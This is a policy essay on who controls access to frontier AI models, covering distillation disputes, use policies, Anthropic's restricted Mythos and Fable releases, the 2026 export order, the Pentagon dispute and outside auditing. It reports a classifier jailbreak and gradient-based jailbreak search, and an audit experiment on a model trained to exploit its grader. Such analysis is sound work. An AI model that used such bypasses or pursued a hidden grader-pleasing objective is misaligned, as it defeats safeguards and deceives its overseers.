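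The signers argue that open weights let more organisations build on advanced models, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They acknowledge that developers lose control of the weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail or be obtained by people who would misuse them. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

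Many of the signers would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for running them. Their argument about competition is still sound, since several companies can offer the same open model and undercut each other. The argument about defence is weaker because most defenders could use a hosted model. It applies mainly to organisations that can't send their code to an outside company or fear that a provider will cut them off. According to Mozilla, the government considered a ban and decided against it.

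An American ban would also have left the leading open-weight models untouched, because their makers are in China.

### Distillation, or learning from another model's answers

Keeping the weights secret doesn't fully protect a closed model, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible answer. A company that uses a competitor's hosted model usually sees only the text, but it can still send in many questions, collect the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that people now use "distillation" loosely for any training of a weaker model on a stronger one's output.

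Developers also distil their own models, for instance to make a cheaper version, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-4 to help train Indeed's smaller model. Distilled models can perform well, but how well depends on their size. Epoch AI compares models distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%. One with 1.5 billion scored 84% on the same problems but only 34% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5% and guessing would score about 25%.

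In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, in breach of the American providers' terms of use, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies also accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

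The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral and common practice and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American firms also distil Chinese models. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

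The spokesperson was right that American firms do this. According to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, the American developer Thinking Machines used material from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. The dispute is therefore mainly about permission. The spokesperson also left the evidence of Chinese distillation largely unanswered. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

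It is much less clear that distillation explains the Chinese companies' success. The agencies' account has some problems with dates. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until that September. They also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but by Raschka's dates, Fable 5 reached the public only about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have any effect on K3.

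Lambert explains that copied answers are most useful early in the training that follows pretraining, when they teach a model how to begin reasoning about a new kind of problem. The developer must then do a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. This stage now contributes more to the final result than it used to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese progress would not stop or slow greatly without access to American models. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could cut the computing a developer needs by several times, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap.

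Providers have only partial remedies against distillation. The US agencies advise them to look for suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which could be serious if the customer makes medical software. A provider can also keep its strongest model for internal use or sell it only to selected customers, which leaves competitors little to copy but also prevents most other people from using the model.

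## Who decides who may use the strongest models

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can choose who uses it. It sets most of the conditions in a contract that customers accept when they open an account. The contract usually contains or refers to an acceptable use policy, a legally binding list of prohibited uses. If a customer breaks the policy, the company can limit how many requests it accepts from them or close their account.

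### What use policies forbid

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different prohibitions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI had 46, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had only six. Disinformation and harassment came up most often, in 26 policies each, while 21 mentioned harm to children.

All 30 policies also ban anything illegal, so a longer list of prohibited uses isn't necessarily stricter. The lists matter more for lawful activities, where the developer alone decides what to allow. Nine start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, prohibited political uses such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Eight developers restricted medical advice. Twenty-two barred customers from building a competing service or training other models on the answers, which protects the developer's business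 more than the public.

Developers can change their usage policies when it suits them. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, which made it easier for the company to work with armed forces. A large customer may also have negotiated its own contract, so outsiders can't always tell from the published policy what that customer is allowed to do.

Klyman found that developers rarely explain how they enforce their policies. The EU's AI Act requires providers to disclose a policy but not to enforce it, whereas Chinese rules require them to act against illegal use. Enforcement gets harder when a cloud company resells the model. Amazon's cloud offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 items compared. Klyman saw little evidence that cloud companies enforce each developer's rules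 separately.

Since then, providers have published more about the abuse they catch. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported breaking up more than 40 networks of accounts that violated its policies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. We know from these reports that providers close accounts, but not what share of the abuse goes unnoticed or how many customers lose their accounts by mistake. Anthropic's figure also suggests how much a determined group can extract before anyone stops it.

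### Checking who the customer is

Many of those fraudulent accounts existed to get around regional bans. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned by firms based in China or other places where it does not sell Claude. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China in July 2024, but Microsoft, which also sold OpenAI's models, did not change its policy for Chinese customers.

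A provider can also ask for proof of identity. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, Anthropic requires a passport or other government document and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features. This check confirms that a customer is a real person but provides little evidence of what that person intends to do.

Providers have therefore turned to trusted access for their models' most dangerous abilities. They vet users individually and give those they approve a model with fewer restrictions. Computer security is the main example, since software that finds a flaw can help someone repair it or break in. OpenAI gives vetted security specialists a version of GPT-5.5 with weaker safeguards so that they can hunt for flaws and study malicious software. Anthropic runs a similar Cyber Verification Program. Since October 2026 it has had three levels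 of access, and only paying customers can apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Trusted access makes sense when the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, but it also gives the provider a new kind of influence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its strongest model. A security firm that gets access can offer its clients something a rival may be unable to match.

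### How Windsurf lost its direct supply

Providers can also cut off a firm that has broken no safety rule. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf relied on. Windsurf made a popular coding tool that let programmers choose among several companies' models, and many programmers preferred Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained publicly that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

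According to press reports at the time, OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve what it had for customers who would stay.

Both reasons make commercial sense. No competition authority would normally expect a company to supply its main rival, and a provider with too few chips cannot meet all demand. But OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf, and Anthropic was selling its own programming tool, Claude Code, to the same customers. An outsider could not tell how much either the shortage or the rivalry mattered.

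Windsurf survived the cut in its access to Claude because it had alternatives. It bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. In July the OpenAI deal collapsed, Google hired Mohan and part of the staff, and Cognition, another developer of coding tools, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf then regained full access to Claude after a change in its likely owner, with no change in the risk of its product.

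Equal-treatment rules like those for electricity companies would have given Windsurf the right to ask for evidence of the shortage. They might also have required longer notice, which would probably have helped more, because a firm can test and switch to another model in three months but can hardly do so in five days.

### Mythos and the first chosen users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few large launch partners and, it said, over 40 other organisations, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Within two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

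On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose organisations that maintain software on which many others depend, so that a successful attack could be catastrophic, and required them to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

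This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair by a supplier protects everyone who uses its software. But Anthropic did not name the new members, so outsiders could not check how it had applied the criteria. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists 15 of the countries, citing the *Financial Times*. These 15 include Britain, Germany, India and Japan, but none is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations to need such abilities eventually, and 200 is at most 0.2 per cent of that number.

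A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a version for everyone, Claude Fable 5. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which replaced the preview for Glasswing partners, but Fable also has classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. If someone asks Fable to find weaknesses in a program, for instance, the classifiers redirect the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well.

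### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the classifiers, known as a jailbreak, that made Fable identify software flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, but also makes competing ones. It reported its concerns to the government, and administration officials say Anthropic did not take them seriously enough.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Its identity checks covered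 only certain features, and a driving licence doesn't show nationality.

Firms that had built products on Fable lost access to it without warning. Some may not have known they used it, since their software moved automatically to Anthropic's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for these hidden connections and to review their promises to customers before switching models. The European Union also lost access. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered it Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation.

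Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable did not prevent attackers from reproducing that attack, because they could download Kimi.

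The government still had some reason for caution. Anthropic admitted that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Officials who have just seen a small bypass cannot easily know whether a large one will follow. That uncertainty would justify urgent testing and perhaps a short pause. It less clearly justified an order based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

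### The list of 26 June and what followed

Two weeks later, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex, and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government did not publish its criteria for choosing the organisations, but Anthropic said they operate and defend critical infrastructure. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that they included many of the largest American firms.

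The government had taken over the choice of users from the company, and the list was narrower. It excluded foreign Glasswing partners, even though many ran power, water or health systems. It also excluded any American organisation that neither Anthropic nor the government had thought of. Fable stayed offline for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | Who could use Fable |
|---|---|---|
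| April | About 50 organisations | Not yet released |
| 2 June | About 200, once they met the security requirements | Not yet released |
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations | The public |
| November | Vetted organisations that apply | The public |

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,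 points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been uncomfortable while officials might switch off its products.

OpenAI had meanwhile restricted its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, without an order. It first released the model only to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with officials. A request like this gives excluded customers even less to challenge than a letter does.

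Foreign organisations waited longest for Mythos. SecurityWeek reported that in August Anthropic was still expanding access together with the US government. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, only US organisations could get access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes. Anthropic keeps these customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Applying is fairer than waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides which applicants to approve.

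### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June orders relied on export law, which normally governs shipments of goods such as chips and weapons parts. The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that such a letter needs no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which do review licence applications. S&P Global also quotes him as denying that the order was "based on a phone call" and attributing it to an assessment of the model's risks.

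Lutnick cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter did not explain why those risks called for a ban that also covered people from other countries, such as Canadians.

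The main legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers send prompts and get answers but never receive the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

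Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Letting a foreigner use a model there is therefore a deemed export only if it releases the technology itself. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the government would most likely argue that it does, because distillation lets a competitor acquire part of the technology. The essay compares this to the compiled programs that people run on their computers. An expert can sometimes work out the source code from such a program, yet the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

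This comparison seems persuasive, though distillation is easier than it was when officials wrote those rules. Before the letter was public, a Lawfare analysis found the export order at least plausible on its face. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later. Without a ruling or a new law, another provider could receive the same kind of letter.

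Members of Congress had been asking for the missing criteria since 18 June. They asked whether the Commerce Department had judged every model by the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### The Pentagon's refusal of two limits

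Anthropic was by then already in court with another part of the government. Earlier in 2026 it had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons. Amodei also warned that AI could combine scattered data, much of which agencies can lawfully buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Defence officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier could not forbid lawful uses.

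When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of military contracts. No American company had received it before. Even so, Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries, according to Chatham House.

The designation led to two court rulings with opposite results. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The California ruling did not free Anthropic from this second designation, because it was made under a different law. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks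 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company applied for a rehearing on 13 October. In mid-November the appeals ruling still stood, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Whose limits should count

A provider can defend setting limits on the ground that sellers are ordinarily free to decide what they sell and for what purpose. The provider also knows the model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, so it is often worth stating in the contract that the model is unfit for some task. A contract may be the only limit where the law has not caught up with a new ability, as Amodei argues is the case with surveillance.

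The government argues that decisions about war and intelligence belong to people who answer to voters and the courts, and voters can't remove Amodei. A company that bans some lawful uses today could ban others later, perhaps during a conflict. This argument grows stronger as the market becomes more concentrated. If the three or four best providers all imposed the same condition, they would in effect be setting military policy.

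Both arguments support the government's right to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company. The Pentagon could do so because OpenAI agreed in February to supply models for classified work. Neither argument justifies punishing Anthropic for proposing its terms. A label meant for suppliers who might sabotage equipment also doesn't obviously fit a company that stated its conditions openly before signing.

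The appeals court's worry about influence deserves more weight. Windsurf had a few days to replace a supplier that no longer wanted its business, and an army can't accept that risk. But every provider that hosts or updates a model can influence it, including the ones the Pentagon still uses. The military could reduce these risks by running a fixed copy on computers it controls, testing each update before installing it, and keeping a second supplier ready.

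An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide that a model is too dangerous to sell. But an election alone does not determine which officials may withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people, or what evidence they need. In June, one department acted through a confidential letter, and members of Congress had to write to ask for its reasons.

### The boards that nobody built

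The Stanford researchers anticipated part of this problem in 2021 and suggested a neutral board to choose the early users of a staged release. Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich detailed a related proposal in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022). A developer would announce which models it could share. Researchers would apply, stating what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. A review board would assess each application, then the developer would release the model or data to those the board approved.

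The 2021 board would have made the most difference to Project Glasswing. It could have published its criteria, heard appeals, and considered whether a hospital network in Kenya needed Mythos more than another large American bank did. Rivals could not have suspected it of favouring its own customers. The 2022 board dealt with research, so it would have helped fewer organisations. But independent researchers with access to Mythos and Fable could have checked whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

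Neither board would have done much for Windsurf, which wanted a steady supply of a model already on sale. They would not have settled the quarrel with the Pentagon either, since it had access to Claude and objected to the conditions. They also could not have overruled the Commerce Department on 12 June, though a respected assessment of the jailbreak might have made the order harder to defend.

Nobody built either board, most likely because no one with the power to do so had much to gain. A provider can use early access to reward partners and attract customers, and both proposals relied on developers to voluntarily give up the choice of who gets it. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, companies also released new models to millions of people almost immediately, so for several years there were few early users to choose. By the time staged release returned with Mythos, the decisions involved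 unrepaired flaws in banks and power grids, which neither companies nor security agencies would readily discuss with a panel of outsiders. Companies that set up a joint board themselves would also have risked a competition case, because they would have been agreeing with rivals on whom to supply.

The closest equivalent in 2026 is a common scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it could be turned into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion is much the same as marginal risk, and on Anthropic's evidence Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on it. A shared scale would give officials and companies specific criteria to argue about. But the companies drafting it sell the models it would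 be used on, and no law requires the government to consider the score before sending another letter.

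## What outsiders are allowed to see and test

In the dispute over Fable in June 2026, everyone who tested the model had a stake in the result. Amazon found the jailbreak, Anthropic later repeated the tests, and the government published no assessment of its own. An independent examiner could have helped, but only with enough access to the model.

The Stanford researchers had recommended such access in 2021. They wanted providers or intermediaries to host models so that independent auditors could prompt them and examine their training data and gradients. (A gradient shows how small changes to an input or a parameter would change the result.) They proposed a neutral board partly because they thought auditors might hesitate to publish unflattering findings if the provider could then shut them out.

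### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its gradients, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access means information about how the company built and used the model, such as its training data and internal test results.

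Suppose an auditor suspects that a hiring tool marks down older applicants.

| Access | A question it can answer | Why less access is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the score change when only the graduation date changes? | A written description of the tool can't show how it treats a real application |
| Internal workings | Does the model still work out applicants' ages when the date is missing? | Fair scores in the test cases don't prove that the model ignores age |
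| Training data | Did the training examples favour younger applicants? | Nobody can read the training examples off the weights |
| Company records | Did the company know before release, and what did it decide? | The data don't show who examined them or what they concluded |

A company need not grant these in order. It could show an auditor its training data, for example, but keep the weights to itself.

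*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that a useful audit requires at least access to a system's outputs, because they provide evidence about the actual system. Auditors can test outputs whatever the system's design, and they can submit thousands of nearly identical job applications to an AI model, far more than a human recruiter would agree to review.

But testing outputs can't rule out a rare failure. If an auditor tests 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A tool that handles a million applications a year could still fail on up to about 1,000 of them, possibly all in one small group. A company that knows the test cases can also train its model to pass them. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that such explanations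 often don't match how the model reached its answer.

Access to a model's internal workings can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor can train a simple classifier to guess from the model's internal numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do this, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A successful classifier is weaker evidence that the model is adjusting them, since a model may register a user's politics without using the information.

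Auditors who have access to a model's gradients can also search efficiently for prompts that defeat its safeguards. Attackers already do this with open-weight models and then try the same prompts on closed ones, a method that produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Auditors can find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it by fine-tuning the model.

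Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared levels of access in a 2025 experiment. They trained a model with a hidden objective of pleasing the system that graded its answers, including by exploiting that system's mistakes. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. The experiment was small, with one planted flaw, and its results can't show how much the weights helped apart from the data.

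Training data can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in widely used image collections because those collections were public. Company records show what the company knew. They also save auditors work, because a developer can take weeks to find settings for fine-tuning a large model, which auditors can reuse if they have the records.

### Who gets in, and on whose terms

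In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted standards for AI audits. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had seen only outputs and limited documents, such as model cards (short summaries of a model's properties and tests).

A few examiners have since had more access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave the evaluation organisation METR the model's reasoning traces, which the model writes before its answer, and answered questions about the model's training. But OpenAI required METR to get approval before publishing its report. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to its strongest models, though officials are not independent researchers and may not publish what they find.

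Outsiders often can't tell who examined a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked at what 13 companies disclose. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among those that did not. Five companies said they gave researchers free use of their models, but only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave outsiders special access and to roughly how many.

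### One flaw's route from a hiring tool to the base model

An auditor who finds a flaw in a product needs a way to get it corrected. The Stanford researchers proposed labelling every product with the foundation model it is built on, so that people could trace a problem to its source. They compared the label to a nutrition label, with the training data and the foundation model as ingredients, and the product's known abilities, weaknesses and biases as its nutritional content.

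They also wanted public channels where downstream developers could report flaws to the model provider, like the public lists of known problems that many software projects keep. A single report might reflect one firm's poor fine-tuning, but similar reports from ten firms would suggest a flaw in the base model.

The hiring tool that marks down older applicants shows how much of this route exists.

| Step | Who acts | The route in 2026 |
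|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | An applicant or researcher | Open if the tool's terms allow testing |
| Report it to the toolmaker | The finder | Partial: many reporting programmes cover only security flaws |
| Locate the cause | The toolmaker | Partial: it can test the base model but not inspect the pretraining data |
| Report it to the model provider | The toolmaker | Partial: it can write privately |
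| Warn other firms that use the model | The provider or the toolmaker | Missing: no shared public record of flaws and no full list of products |
| Correct the base model | The provider | Open, if it accepts that the model is at fault |
| Pass on the correction | The provider, then the toolmaker | Partial: firms on older or downloaded versions must switch |

The toolmaker can look for the cause by running the same applications through the base model without the toolmaker's instructions or fine-tuning. If the results still favor younger candidates, the toolmaker has a good reason to contact the provider. Switching providers may not solve the problem, because Bone and colleagues found a bias against older candidates in an experiment with models from ten providers.

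The biggest gap is that customers have no way to learn from each other's private reports. Another hiring firm may be using the same model and rejecting the same people without knowing what the first firm found. The provider may also treat each complaint as that customer's problem. The gap is somewhat smaller for open-weight models, because people can discuss faults publicly on the sites that host them.

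A public list would not fill this gap by itself, because a firm that discloses that its hiring tool discriminates by age risks lawsuits and bad publicity. Firms would probably report more faults through an intermediary that removed their names, but the provider would then find it harder to reproduce those faults.

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) started a public record that could help with warnings. It lists datasets, models and applications and shows which depend on which, for instance that Microsoft's search engine Bing relies on GPT-4. By 16 March 2023 the record covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies among them.

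Someone who finds a flaw in a model can follow these links to products that may have inherited it. But a link doesn't show whether fine-tuning removed the flaw or how many people the product affects. A missing link is even less informative, since a hiring firm that doesn't disclose its model won't have one. Seventy applications were also a tiny share of the products then in use. The later supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues covers far more organisations, but it mostly records their dealings, from which an applicant can't learn which model processed a particular résumé.

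### Protection for people who test

Testing for bias or unsafe behaviour can look like abuse, because a researcher may send hundreds of invented applications or deliberately ask for answers that the provider forbids. The provider can then close the researcher's account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that this implicit threat discourages independent safety research, which lacks the protections that security research has.

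*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow established rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from losing their accounts. Under the proposal, a company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

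The established rules for reporting flaws come from computer security. In coordinated disclosure, a tester tells the maker about a flaw privately, gives it time to fix the problem (often 90 days), and then publishes. This suits a jailbreak, which criminals could use as soon as they heard of it. It works less well for a biased hiring tool, because revealing that the tool rejects older people doesn't help anyone do harm, and the rejections continue while the maker works on a fix. For flaws of this kind, the Stanford researchers' public list seems better than a long private wait.

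The protections that companies and governments have adopted mostly cover security research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop reports. That did not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". OpenAI invites people to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, and pays rewards through a separate programme. A researcher who finds age bias can't be confident that either company's policy applies.

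In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, introduced a broader safe harbour for research on AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues claims against them. The announcement names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

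The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, a serious limit when several firms supply one product. A recruitment firm could invite researchers to test its tool, but it could not make the promise on behalf of the provider of the underlying model. If the tests broke the provider's use policy, the provider could suspend the recruitment firm's account and take the tool offline. Researchers would be much safer if providers extended their own promises to authorised tests of products built on their models.

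### A score for what companies publish

Most people will never audit a model, so they depend on what its provider publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures this with 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. The researchers draw them from AI literature and lessons from earlier editions, then ask outside experts to review them. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects.

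Each indicator is worth one point. Two researchers score each company separately, and in 2025 they agreed in 89.4% of cases. They settled the rest by discussion and let the companies respond, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it shows, so a company can earn one for describing poor working conditions among the people who label its data. Disclosing an organisation chart earns as much as disclosing a pre-release risk assessment.

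The Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. But comparing the same companies' published scores over time shows that much of the fall reflects a change in which companies were assessed.

| Average score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |
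| The nine companies in the last two editions | not all scored | 55 | 49 |
| The six companies in all three editions | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Even these comparisons are rough, because the indicators changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company's score may therefore have fallen because it published less or because the researchers asked for more.

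Stanford CRFM also changed how it collected the information. In 2024 every company in the index wrote its own report, often adding facts it had never published. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to do this fell from 74% to 30%. The researchers wrote reports for six companies with help from an AI agent, and these companies scored about half as high as those that wrote their own.

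Individual answers are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider in its report. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, with an average score of 15%. They also scored low for disclosing how people use their models (25%), the computing power behind them (26%) and their effects after release (29%). No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities, so readers of the test results can't tell how many of the answers the model had already seen.

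IBM's score shows that a company can publish this information and stay in business, but IBM's position is unusual. It sells mainly to other firms, which want to know what they are building on. It also put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small fraction of what a leading model costs, so it had less to lose by explaining how it made the model.

The 2025 edition came out that December and appears to be the latest. Its scores therefore predate enforcement of the AI Act's documentation rules for model providers.

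### Trade secrets and security

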